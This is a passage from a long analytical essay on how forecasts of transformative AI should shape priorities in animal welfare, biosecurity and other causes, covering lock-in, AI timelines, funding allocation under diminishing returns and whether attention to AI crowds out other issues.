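This is a good objection to plans that depend on AI being very good at biology but very bad at politics. It doesn't apply to ordinary campaigns, which the essay still describes as worthwhile in case AI progress stalls. As Clatterbuck and her co-author point out, the same strangeness makes work on AI hard to judge. A law written for today's AI companies may fit the future no better than a law about cages.

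### What could outlast the change

Vaintrob and West would accept a specific reason to expect a reform to last. The clearest cases are decisions open to *lock-in*, which makes them very hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the main treaty on outer space, which has lasted nearly 60 years with almost no changes. They expect countries to make major new agreements about space by around 2027. If AI later makes it possible to settle other planets, those agreements could shape who settles them and under what rules.

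They also describe a bargain that is possible only before anyone builds superintelligence. The United States and China could agree that whichever builds it first will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. While neither knows who will win, a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources may look better to each than a 20% chance of having everything. The winner would have much less reason to make such an offer afterwards. Similarly, almost everyone within a country can support limits on power until they know who is about to gain it. Waiting for AI's advice on such agreements would be a mistake even if the advice were good, because by then people may know who will hold power.

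Lock-in can also preserve bad rules. American law requires the Department of Agriculture to buy surplus farm products. Vaintrob and West worry that such a law, perhaps enforced by AI, could keep animals on farms even if nobody wanted to eat them. For advocates who share this worry, repealing an old law might matter more than passing a new one.

Others think that early moral change could be decisive because it may shape the values of AI. They expect AI systems, which learn from what people write, to soon make most of the choices that affect animals. A campaign against cages could fail with every company it targets and still leave a record, from which AI could learn, that many people thought cages were wrong. More directly, Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, lists animal welfare among the things to weigh. One advocate at first credited this line for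 Claude's better results in tests on animal welfare, but later decided that Anthropic's general approach to training was more likely the cause.

Vaintrob and West doubt that such efforts would carry over to much more powerful systems, which companies may train in different ways. Even if the values lasted, competition could override them, just as it makes it hard today for a kind farmer to survive while charging cage-free prices. Fixed values can also backfire. West's example is a declaration of nature's rights that says no being should have its genetic structure modified in a way that threatens its healthy functioning. People might read this as forbidding changes that would let farmed animals feel less pain, even though it sounds friendly to animals.

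Some advocates answer that the future could contain so many animals that even a tiny chance of influencing it is worth taking. Vaintrob and West reply that without a specific reason to expect good, the influence is about as likely to do harm. This seems right for a promise by one restaurant chain, and probably for a rule about cages. The objection is weaker for treaties and limits on power, where MacAskill and Moorhouse can explain why the opportunity comes early and why the result might last. A hen campaigner who wanted her work to outlast the changes AI brings would probably do better to seek a broad legal duty to consider animals' welfare, which could apply to whatever replaces egg farms.

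### Reforms that AI makes more valuable

Controls on the ingredients for biological weapons are one of the Rethink Priorities researchers' examples of work that AI could make more useful. Someone who wants such a weapon needs both knowledge and materials. While few people have the knowledge, controls on materials stop few who could have succeeded. Suppose 100 people want to build a weapon and two of them know how. Controls that stop nine buyers in ten would then stop about two people. If AI gave 50 of them the knowledge, the same controls would stop 45. (Five would still get through, so the world would be more dangerous overall.)

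AI does seem to be removing the first barrier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI now matches or beats experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, but how much this adds to the real danger is uncertain, partly because some experts think that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still hold novices back. *Building Barricades* (2026) expects knowledge to become less of an obstacle over time. DNA suppliers already check orders for viruses, dangerous bacteria and protein toxins. The paper recommends that they also check for key enzymes used to make other toxins, and that chemical suppliers check who is buying certain ingredients. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), American policy has begun to put more emphasis on such screening, but the international treaty against biological weapons still has no system for verifying that countries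 comply.

The same reasoning applies wherever AI removes one obstacle and leaves another. If AI solves the scientific problems of cultivated meat, bans and slow regulators will still keep it from shoppers. Moulange and McAuliffe therefore expect political strategy, regulatory capacity and consumer research to become more important and more neglected as the technical work speeds up. Similarly, a network of rural clinics becomes more valuable if AI will soon produce better medicines for it to distribute.

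AI could also make existing promises to animals easier to enforce. *How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions?* describes how AI could check continuous farm footage, supply records and satellite images to see whether companies keep their promises. Few companies would volunteer the footage, so campaigners might ask for access to it when negotiating new promises. The same monitoring could make farms more profitable, or help a company argue that its cages are acceptable because AI monitors them. Some advocates want to restrict harmful uses of AI on farms before they spread, but Vaintrob and West were tentatively sceptical of this because the projects they knew of would take years to produce benefits.

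One reader of the Rethink Priorities essay doubted that there are many such cases, since a project that already looked excellent will not usually look much better once people take AI into account. The controls on weapon ingredients fit this view, because the researchers had described them as a good but not great investment before considering AI. Such projects may therefore be more common among the ideas that a campaigner once considered and turned down than among those already under way.

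## Comparing work on AI with work on other reforms

Even if a cage ban survived the AI transition intact, the campaigner who won it might have done more good by working on AI.

*Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, the Rethink Priorities essay on three ways AI might undercut other causes, set this outweighing argument aside as too big a question, but readers raised it in reply. One reader agreed that much other work was about as valuable as before, but thought it "almost always outweighed in importance". Clatterbuck replied that she doubted this holds generally, because some large projects on factory farming or climate change could have huge effects in areas where AI may not achieve much. Another reader worried that people would ask only whether AI had made their work useless, when they should ask whether they could be doing something much better.

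The case for working on AI is that it could soon have enormous effects, and that a small number of people may be able to alter its course. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, estimated in his book *The Precipice* that the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century was 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons. He has since revised the figures slightly. By those estimates, AI is a hundred times as dangerous, but a donor also needs to know how much of each risk a given sum would remove. If a million dollars would remove a thousandth of the nuclear risk but only a millionth of the AI risk, spending it on nuclear risk would do ten times as much good.

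### Whether AI work is as good as it looks

Even if a hen campaign will achieve little, work on AI won't necessarily achieve more. Clatterbuck and her co-author point out that an AI project might make a good outcome only a fraction of a percentage point more likely, and that its supporters might be wrong about which outcome is good. A five-year animal project with fairly predictable results could be a better use of money.

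Work on AI can also do harm, since even a project meant to make AI safer might bring transformative AI closer. Suppose an AI project has a 60% chance of doing 200 units of good, a 30% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of doing 300 units of harm. Its expected value is 90 units, less than the 100 units from a year's work on a cage ban that keeps its full value. The risk of harm is more a reason to choose carefully among AI projects than to avoid them all. Helping a regulator understand more powerful systems probably carries much less of this risk than training people who might go on to build them.

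Skills don't fully transfer between causes either. Suppose an experienced AI policy worker achieves 200 units in a year, and the hen campaigner would manage only a quarter of that. Switching would then give 50 units, compared with 100 for staying. But if the campaigner could run the same kind of corporate campaign on AI companies and achieve 80% as much as the experienced worker, switching would give 160.

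Retraining also takes time. A campaigner who spends two years on a course has five years left to use it if transformative AI is seven years away, and none if it is two years away. Short timelines are the usual reason for switching to work on AI, but they also reduce what a switch can achieve, unless the campaigner can be useful almost at once.

The line between AI and other causes isn't always clear. Work against pandemics builds disease detection systems and habits of international cooperation, and Clatterbuck and her co-author suggest that both could help in an AI crisis. Some work on AI is also about animals. Dickens looked at two areas in a review of the AI safety landscape, advocacy about existential risk and making transformative AI go well for animals. Someone who campaigns for hens might find the second much easier to enter.

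Dickens preferred policy advocacy to technical safety research, mainly because advocacy is much more neglected. Such choices depend on how much good one more person would do, not on the average person's contribution. The first few people in a field may achieve a huge amount because they take the best projects, but a newcomer has to choose from what is left. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* similarly concludes that people who enter the other areas it recommends would generally do more good than extra people in technical safety or safety-related governance. On both views, a cause can matter enormously even if another person would do more good outside its best-known jobs.

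### How much effort to move

Diminishing returns also affect how a large funder should divide its money. Imagine a funder that pays for all the work on two causes, AI and hens, and wants the largest total benefit. Each cause has a value, v, that determines how much good a given effort does. Suppose first that the benefit grows as the square root of the effort, so that four times the effort does twice as much good:

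benefit = v × √effort

The funder should keep moving money until the last dollar does the same amount of good in both causes. Under this formula, the last dollar does v/(2√effort) units of good. Setting the two causes equal gives

effort on hens / effort on AI = (value of hen work / value of AI work)²

If work on AI and work on hens are equally valuable, each should get half the total effort. If the hen work loses half its value, it should get a quarter as much effort as AI, or a fifth of the total. If it loses 90%, it should get a hundredth as much, or about 1% of the total.

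If the benefit instead grows as the logarithm of the effort, each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good. The last dollar then does v/effort units of good, so the efforts should be in the same ratio as the values, not their squares.

| Value that hen work keeps | Share with square-root returns | Share with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% | 33% |
| 30% | 8% | 23% |
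| 10% | 1% | 9% |

The reader who thought AI might remove 50–90% of the value of other causes used 30% as an example of how much value factory farming work might keep. Two funders could both accept that figure while one gives hens nearly three times as much as the other.

Only the ratio of the values matters, so the table applies both when AI makes a hen campaign less valuable and when AI work is worth more than the campaign. For example, a campaign that keeps its full value but competes with AI work worth ten times as much also gets 1% or 9%.

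The shape of the returns matters so much because it determines how far funding for a cause must fall before its last dollar does as much good as one spent on AI. If hen work loses half its value, its last dollar must become twice as productive to match AI's again. With logarithmic returns, the funder would halve spending on hens relative to AI. Square-root returns diminish more slowly, so the funder would have to cut that relative spending to a quarter of its earlier level. If returns didn't diminish at all, the better cause would get all the money, however small its lead.

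Returns fall slowly when a cause has many projects that are nearly as good as the best one, such as installing the same stunning machine in one slaughter plant after another. They fall quickly when there are a few excellent projects and the rest are much worse. A funder can get some idea of this by listing what it would cut first. (The logarithmic formula breaks down for very small efforts, because it makes spending nothing at all infinitely bad.)

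A funder that gets the split wrong can lose less value than the table suggests. With square-root returns, if hen work has lost half its value, a funder that keeps splitting its money evenly still gets 95% of the best possible total. Putting everything into AI gets only 89%, so overreacting is worse here than not reacting. If hen work has lost 90% of its value, an even split gets 77% of the best total, and putting everything into AI gets more than 99%.

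Most donors control a small part of the money in either cause, so they have to start from what others give. Suppose others spend $100 million a year on AI and $10 million on hens, the good done in each cause grows with the square root of its funding, and hen work does half as much good as AI work at equal funding. With AI spending at $100 million, the ideal amount for hens would be $25 million. Hens get less than that, so the next dollar does about 1.6 times as much good there, and a small donor should give everything to hens. If others already spent $50 million on hens, that donor should give everything to AI.

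One reader of the Rethink Priorities essay proposed that funders spend more on AI and less on slow projects in global poverty, animal welfare and climate change. The reader would keep funding for nuclear and pandemic risks steady because AI could make those dangers worse.

Timing affects the calculation by changing how much the work is worth. The cage ban's value fell from 30 units to 7.0 assuming a median of ten years until AI makes the ban obsolete. If all hen work lost the same proportion of its value and AI work lost none, hen work's share would fall from 50% to 5% with square-root returns, or to 19% with logarithmic returns. But timing also affects the value of AI work. If AI arrives early, there is less time to do that work, but the work that gets done may matter more.

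### Planning without a date

In March 2026, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published Ord's *Broad Timelines*. Ord argues that it is a mistake to handle uncertainty about timing by planning for the single most likely date, as many people do. Well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years, and most forecasters' own ranges are wide. Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. The median is 2038, with an 80% chance that the date is between three and a hundred years away.

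Even people known for short timelines can give a wide range of dates. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress. Ord divided Kokotajlo's March forecast by American presidential term. It gave a 28% chance that AI will match top human experts at almost all mental work during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. On this forecast, anyone who planned only for the most likely term would have about a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

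A hen welfare campaigner can use these forecasts in the same way. A ban that takes effect in 2035 would come about halfway through the third of those terms. It had roughly a 30% chance of taking effect before the AI arrived on Kokotajlo's forecast, and a better than even chance on Ord's.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By November, Lifland and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, thought that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, already higher than the 28% Kokotajlo had given for a presidential term that runs until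 January 2029.

This weakens part of Ord's argument. Disagreement among experts is a good reason for a wide range, but it doesn't show where the middle should be. Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, and Todd found that even AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic. A reader could reasonably keep a range as wide as Ord's but center it earlier.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and plans for both an early and a late arrival. On this view, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback for a later arrival.

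Ord's advice is to hold a *portfolio*, a mix of projects that pay off at different times. Governments and universities should do more to prepare for AI arriving soon. People already working on AI may have the opposite fault, and be betting on an early arrival when they mean only to insure against one. Ord thinks they undervalue work that needs five years or more, such as founding a research field, building a movement, training students or writing a book. (The list also includes a major career change, so a campaigner who leaves hens for AI is taking on a slow project.)

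A book takes about five years to have much effect, including the time to write it, publish it and find readers. Ord sees only about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time, so a new book would keep about 80% of its value. Although Ord used to think there was no time to write another book, it would still be worth writing one unless something faster was nearly as good.

The best slow projects can be many times as good as the faster alternatives. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined since. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for AI. However, Giving What We Can is a founder's own example of something that worked, and most new organisations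 don't grow like that.

Slow projects also have to work in conditions that differ from today's. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, Ord expects other politicians to be in power by then, and he thinks other companies may lead the field and unemployment could be above 10%. Campaigners for slow reforms should therefore be wary of tying them to one government's priorities, or of giving up principles to please people who may soon lose their influence.

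### Leverage

A timeline can deserve more attention than its probability alone would justify if work does more good on that timeline. *Leverage* is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be correct. To decide which timeline to plan for, you multiply each one's probability by its leverage. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI arrives soon and a 70% chance that it arrives late, but a year of work does three times as much good if it arrives soon. The early arrival has a weight of 0.9 and the late one 0.7, so it makes sense to focus on the early arrival even though it is less likely.

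*What considerations influence whether I have more influence* suggests that if AI arrives soon, each person working on AI safety may have more influence, because few people will have worked on it. Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that AI resembling today's is easier to plan for than whatever might follow years of slow progress. But many people in the field are still junior and would have more influence if AI took longer.

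Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) compares three scenarios, in which AI can do all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, the world is much like today's, and one of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first. Progress then speeds up very quickly, with no binding international agreements about it. By 2035, China could be ahead, or a government project could have overtaken the companies, but institutions will have had years to get used to AI. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and progress after that point is probably slower.

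Forethought considers work that reduces the risk of AI taking over and work that improves the future if it doesn't, for example by preventing someone from using AI to stage a coup. The value of preventing a takeover depends on how good the future would be without one, so removing one percentage point of risk is worth less if a dictator is likely to seize power anyway.

The note's two writers separately estimated how good that future would be in each scenario. Each multiplied four probabilities, for avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having enough people in power with good values, and avoiding failures as those people work out what they want and bargain over it. One writer got 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. The other got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both therefore put 2035 highest, about 30–50% above 2027 and 55–90% above 2045. In 2027 the main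 problem is a greater risk that a few people seize power, and in 2045 it is the greater influence of authoritarian governments. (The first writer's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which would reduce the 90% to about 75%.)

These figures are guesses, and Forethought thought that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 on top. The absolute numbers also differ by a factor of three to five. The exercise is useful mainly as a reminder that preventing one disaster is worth more when other things are likely to go well.

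Which scenario to focus on depends on who is doing the work. For someone who could remove one percentage point of takeover risk in the 2035 scenario, the 2027 scenario offers more leverage only if they could remove more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage this. Funders probably can't, because new projects need time to hire and train people before they can spend large sums well. Funders are also more likely to have time to pay for large amounts of AI labour on safety if the date is later. Forethought therefore suggests that funders focus on 2035. For work on improving the future in other ways, it tentatively favours dates around 2045, partly because a takeover looks less likely on longer timelines.

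### What carries over to other reforms

Ord and Forethought both write about work on AI, and neither compares it with campaigns for hen welfare or against malaria, so their work gives no basis for applying Forethought's percentages to a cage ban. The argument from neglect doesn't apply to a cage ban either, because nobody gains extra influence over hen cages if AI arrives early.

Ord's calculation for the book does apply to other reforms, because it works for anything that is useful only if it is finished before AI arrives. Multiplying probability by leverage also works, but for a slow reform it gives the most weight to late arrival. Suppose the cage ban does one unit of good a year from the start of 2035, and AI ends the benefits at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The ban would do 0, 1 or 11 units of good. If the three dates are equally likely, its expected value is four units, and eleven-twelfths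 of that comes from the 2045 case.

The campaigner should therefore design the ban for the case where AI comes late, even if it is more likely to come early, because the ban does almost no good if AI comes early. Whether to run the campaign still depends on how likely AI is to come late.

Forethought's distinction between workers and funders is also useful for animal welfare, but its advice could be reversed there. A donor can pay for a shrimp stunner that will be working within two years, while a lobbyist may need most of a decade to get a law passed. The donor would then gain more from planning for advanced AI to arrive early, and the lobbyist from planning for it to arrive late.

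### Doing the urgent work first

One reader of Delaney's post suggested that people should start with work that matters only if AI arrives soon, because it can't be put off, and do work for a late arrival afterward if they still have the chance.

The rule relies on *option value*, the benefit of being able to change plans once you know more. Delaney agrees that moving from short-timeline work to long-timeline work is generally easier than the reverse. If AI progress turns out to be slow, there will be time to make a new plan. The rule works well for anything that extra money can speed up. For example, a donor who puts off buying stunning machines until 2033 can probably still have them running within a couple of years.

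Postponing work and spending more later works badly for *serial* work, whose steps have to happen one after another. Suppose a donor spends 2027 to 2032 on urgent AI projects, sees that transformative AI hasn't arrived, and starts the cage campaign in January 2033. Even with eight times the money, the donor couldn't finish an eight-year campaign in one year, because campaigners would still have to win over legislators and farmers would still need time to rebuild their barns. The first hens would leave their cages in 2041 instead of 2035.

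If egg producers would have given up cages by 2065 anyway, the ban now has 24 years to do good instead of 30, and AI could still arrive in the meantime. If the median estimate in 2033 is ten more years, the delayed ban is worth 6.5 units, whereas a campaign started in 2027 would by then be worth 10.6. Waiting therefore loses about two-fifths of the ban's value in the very case for which the donor was saving the slow work. The rule ignores this loss, though the urgent projects may have justified it.

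Movements lose even more from a late start because their growth compounds. Forethought puts the effective altruism community's historical growth at 10–25% a year. At those rates, a movement that starts six years late will be smaller by a factor of 1.8 to 3.8 on any later date. Delaney makes an exception to the option value argument for this kind of work, where many things have to happen in order, and mentions some international agreements as another example. Forethought also warns that some long-timeline work loses value if people put it off. Its examples of long-timeline work include building an AI safety field in China and supporting candidates for junior offices who may later rise to more influential ones.

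A donor can sometimes avoid most of the loss by funding only the slow early work at first. The hen campaign's first three years, when the campaigner is building support, may cost little compared with passing the ban and defending it in court. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, the donor will have wasted only a few salaries. If it doesn't, the campaign will be on schedule and the larger spending can begin. This approach wouldn't help with a project that needs most of its money at the start, such as a factory for cultivated meat.

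Serial work also suffers when people change plans too often. Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later after 2023 and then sharply earlier in 2026. A campaigner who dropped an eight-year campaign whenever such forecasts moved earlier, and began again whenever they moved later, would never finish one. A movement may find it easier to keep slow projects going if its members specialise. Those who can achieve something within a year could plan for AI to arrive early, while others keep working on the cage ban unless the chance of finishing it in time becomes too small to justify the effort.

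## Whether attention to AI comes at the expense of other issues

A movement can let some members work on AI while others keep campaigning against cages for hens, but the two groups may still need the same donors, legislators and news coverage. If the supply of these is fixed, other issues lose whatever AI gains, but if it can grow, the hen campaign may lose very little. Whether it can grow differs for a person's working time, an organisation's budget, a legislature's agenda and the public's concern.

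### What is fixed, and for how long

Working time is the simplest case. A hen welfare campaigner who spends one day a week on AI has four left for hens. The campaign loses less than a day's work if someone else can fill in. For example, if it uses the saved salary to hire a replacement for that day who is 80% as productive, it loses a fifth of a day's work each week.

Once a board has approved the year's budget, money for an AI project has to come from something else in that budget. Over several years the budget can grow, and the effect on other issues then depends on where the new money comes from. Suppose a charity raises $10 million for a new AI programme. Donors who would otherwise have kept their money give $7 million, donors to other AI groups give $2 million, and donors to hen campaigns give $1 million. Hen campaigns then lose ten cents for each dollar the programme raises. In a small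 movement that depends on one or two large funders, the loss could be much closer to a full dollar.

Legislatures can add staff and committees only slowly, and the number of days on which they can vote hardly changes. Public concern has no such built-in limit. Someone can start worrying about AI without worrying less about the welfare of hens, so we need evidence to know whether concern about one issue reduces concern about another.

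### How a legislature divides its attention

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner have measured what the US Congress pays attention to by counting its hearings since 1946. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner 2005) reports that Congress reached about 1,700 hearings a year in the mid-1970s, stayed near that level for two decades, and cut back sharply after Republicans won both houses in 1994. Its capacity therefore changes over the decades, but Jones and Baumgartner consider it strictly limited at any one time, because new problems can develop much faster than a government can add the capacity to deal with them.

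If Congress held 1,700 hearings a year and gave 100 of them to AI, it would have about 6% fewer for everything else. Few people would mind much if that cut were spread evenly, but the lost hearings would probably come from issues that were barely going to get one. Jones and Baumgartner argue that attention doesn't divide into small increments, since a person or a political system is either attending to something or not.

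Committees ease the problem by working in parallel. One can take evidence on hen cages while another questions the heads of AI companies. But a major policy change still needs the attention of the whole legislature, where it has to wait its turn with every other issue. A cage ban could progress steadily in committee for years, unaffected by AI, and then wait a long time for a vote.

Other issues can crowd out even problems that voters feel directly. In the 1950s and 1960s, congressional hearings on the economy often did not track the unemployment rate. Jones and Baumgartner think this was probably because the Cold War, the Vietnam War and unrest in American cities were competing for Congress's attention.

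An issue can also lose attention without another issue taking it. Congressional hearings on business and finance tripled between the late 1940s and the early 1990s, then fell quickly as Congress held fewer hearings in general. Hearings on regulating business fell more than those on promoting it. Jones and Baumgartner believe this loss of interest contributed to the economic bubble of the late 1990s and worsened the corporate scandals that followed. If hearings on animal welfare fell while hearings on AI rose, a campaigner would need to check for a general decline in hearings before blaming AI.

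Attention also comes in bursts. *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner, 2006) starts from the observation that most policies stay much the same for long periods and occasionally change a great deal. Usually, a small community of officials, interest groups and committee members handles an issue with little outside interference and has little reason to change existing arrangements. Opponents who keep losing inside that community can appeal to people outside it, often by changing how those people see the issue. In the 1950s, Americans thought of nuclear power mainly as progress, but by the 1960s they had begun to associate it with danger to workers and the environment. Once an issue reaches the national leadership, a lot can change at once.

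In most years AI can't push hen cages off the national agenda, because they aren't on it. The danger is that AI will dominate the agenda in the one year when cages would otherwise have reached it. Suppose cages would reach the agenda in one year out of ten, and AI dominates it in two of the ten. If the timing is unrelated, there is a one-in-five chance that they overlap. If AI dominates for the whole decade, an overlap is certain.

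Existing rules tend to stay in place when they get little attention, so a crowded agenda is a bigger risk to the campaigner in 2029, before the cage ban passes, than in 2036, after it has.

### Why interest rises and fades

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs proposed an "issue-attention cycle" to describe how the American public gains and loses interest in domestic problems. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists its five stages. In the first, a problem exists but most people take little notice. They then discover it with alarm and are enthusiastic about solving it. In the third stage they realise what real progress would cost, in the fourth their interest gradually declines, and in the fifth the issue enters a "post-problem" stage. The paper also found that organisations were most active on an issue either when public concern was at its peak or just afterwards.

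If interest in AI follows this pattern, it will crowd out other issues only temporarily, and a slow campaign could outlast it. A cage ban ready for a vote in 2030 might arrive after the public has grown tired of AI. But Downs's cycle best describes a problem that stays roughly the same while people get bored or discouraged. AI keeps changing, so a new model or a wave of layoffs could revive fading alarm. Someone who expects transformative AI soon has little reason to expect a long decline in interest before it arrives.

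The best-known theory of policy windows comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain, Kingdon divided policymaking into three "streams": problems, policies and politics. A window is an opportunity, often brief, to join them. For that to happen, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), people must be paying close attention to a problem at the same time as a workable solution exists and policymakers have both a motive and an opportunity to choose it. Many windows open, but most close before anyone uses them.

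Attention often moves to another problem before policymakers can work out a solution, so advocates may need to have one ready in advance. Suppose bird flu kills millions of caged hens, egg prices double, and for a few weeks ministers want to be seen changing how farms keep hens. A campaigner can use those weeks if they already have a drafted bill and an estimate of its cost, but not if they have only raised awareness. If AI keeps producing emergencies, attention may move on sooner, which would make preparation more important.

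### Whether worry runs out

The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. Researchers had an unusually good chance to test this during the COVID-19 pandemic, because a major new worry appeared within weeks.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tracked reported worry and attention, along with Twitter and news coverage, in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not become less worried about it. The researchers concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence that the same is true of worry.

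British data show the same split between concern and attention. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. Their rating of its seriousness for themselves and their families fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Most of the sample's beliefs about whether climate change was real became very slightly firmer. Over roughly the same period, however, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

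The drop was larger on American Facebook. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) counted how often people shared links whose title or description mentioned climate change or global warming. These made up 0.25% of all shared links on a typical day before late March 2020 and 0.05% in the months after, a fall of 80%. The number of climate links also fell, so more posts about COVID-19 can't explain the result. Sharing recovered for a while in the autumn, probably because of record wildfires, heat and drought, and then fell again.

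The surveys and the social media data are easier to reconcile if we consider what each asks of people. Telling an interviewer that you are worried costs nothing, but finding and sharing an article takes time. Spisak and colleagues also suspect that some people tell interviewers they care about climate change because it sounds good. A campaigner needs supporters who will write to a legislator or give money, and those actions are more like sharing an article than answering a survey. The pandemic data therefore give less comfort to other campaigns than the findings on worry suggest. (The pandemic also closed schools and shops. AI would have to become a similar emergency before a fall of 80% became a reasonable guess.)

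Some studies do find that worries compete. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews research suggesting that the recession after 2008 reduced concern about climate change in Britain and the United States. It also describes an experiment by Genschel and colleagues in European countries that Russia had not attacked. People supported climate policies less after reading a message that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression than after reading one only about the climate. The experiment measured support for policies, which matters to campaigners because it can fall even if worry does not.

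Błaszczyk and Dyczek's evidence comes from a survey of 2,014 adults in wartime Ukraine in autumn 2023. About 56% of people who said the war had completely changed their lives were highly worried about harm from climate-related weather in the next three years, compared with 44% of those whose lives had changed least. One possible reason is that a disaster makes other disasters easier to imagine. But a single survey can't establish this, since anxious people may give high answers to both questions, and Ukraine was having a drought at the time.

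Attention to one issue can also increase attention to another. Zhu's *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* sets out a mathematical model in which issues compete for a public agenda of limited size. Zhu tested it on three issues of the time and found examples of this effect as well as of competition. News about AI and jobs might similarly increase interest in unemployment benefits while reducing interest in hen welfare.

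### What a poll can reveal about crowding out

Polls that ask for the country's most important problem can exaggerate how much one issue crowds out others. Gallup has asked Americans a version of this question for decades, and Jones and Baumgartner use the share of answers that name each issue. These shares must add up to 100%, so if AI rises from 1% of answers to 11%, the other issues together must lose ten percentage points, even if people are just as worried about them as before. Jones and Baumgartner point out that the data don't record what people would have ranked second.

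A better test would be to ask the same people to rate each issue separately, before and after a period of heavy news about AI. Evensen and colleagues did this for climate change and COVID-19. If AI rose in the rankings while ratings for animal welfare held steady, the change in rank would not be evidence that people cared less about animal welfare.

Public concern does not always determine what a legislature does. Jones and Baumgartner compared congressional hearings with public opinion and with conditions in the country. They found that unemployment led to hearings on the economy only if the public was worried about the economy. Hearings on crime followed the rate of violent crime, and for long periods moved in the opposite direction from public concern. Public concern made no difference to hearings on welfare. A loss of public interest in hen cages would therefore do more damage if legislators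 treat the issue as they treat the economy than if they treat it as they treat welfare.

### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

The argument about distraction has been fiercest within AI policy. Many people who work on discrimination, surveillance or misinformation think that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A committee of Britain's House of Lords was milder. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee would not rule out a catastrophe, but said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

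*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes a detailed case against longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. It objects that longtermists multiply a small and speculative chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, and that no violation of anyone's rights today can outweigh the result. It adds that this focus on extinction suits AI companies, because a hypothetical catastrophe doesn't threaten their profits, whereas rules against present harms might.

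As evidence of influence, Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. They also describe an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

These facts show that people worried about extinction have money and access. To show that they took attention from other issues, we would also need to know what the money and the senator's time would otherwise have gone to. Some of the $336 million might have gone to malaria or farm animals, but very little of it would probably have funded work on biased algorithms. The objection to multiplying by the number of future people is about which problem deserves priority. It could be correct even if warnings about extinction had taken no attention from other issues.

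*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the steps of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. One step is that such talk increases hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did bring in investment, someone would still have to show that this reduced attention to present harms. The investment could easily increase that attention, since more people would be using AI and running into its faults.

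*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the argument on 10,800 members of the public between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi published their hypotheses and methods in advance.

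Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts: one group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. The control group read none. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and openings in the manner of the *New York Times*.

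Participants in the first experiment then rated how likely AI was to cause or be capable of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this measure mixed up two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. They used all three measures in the third experiment.

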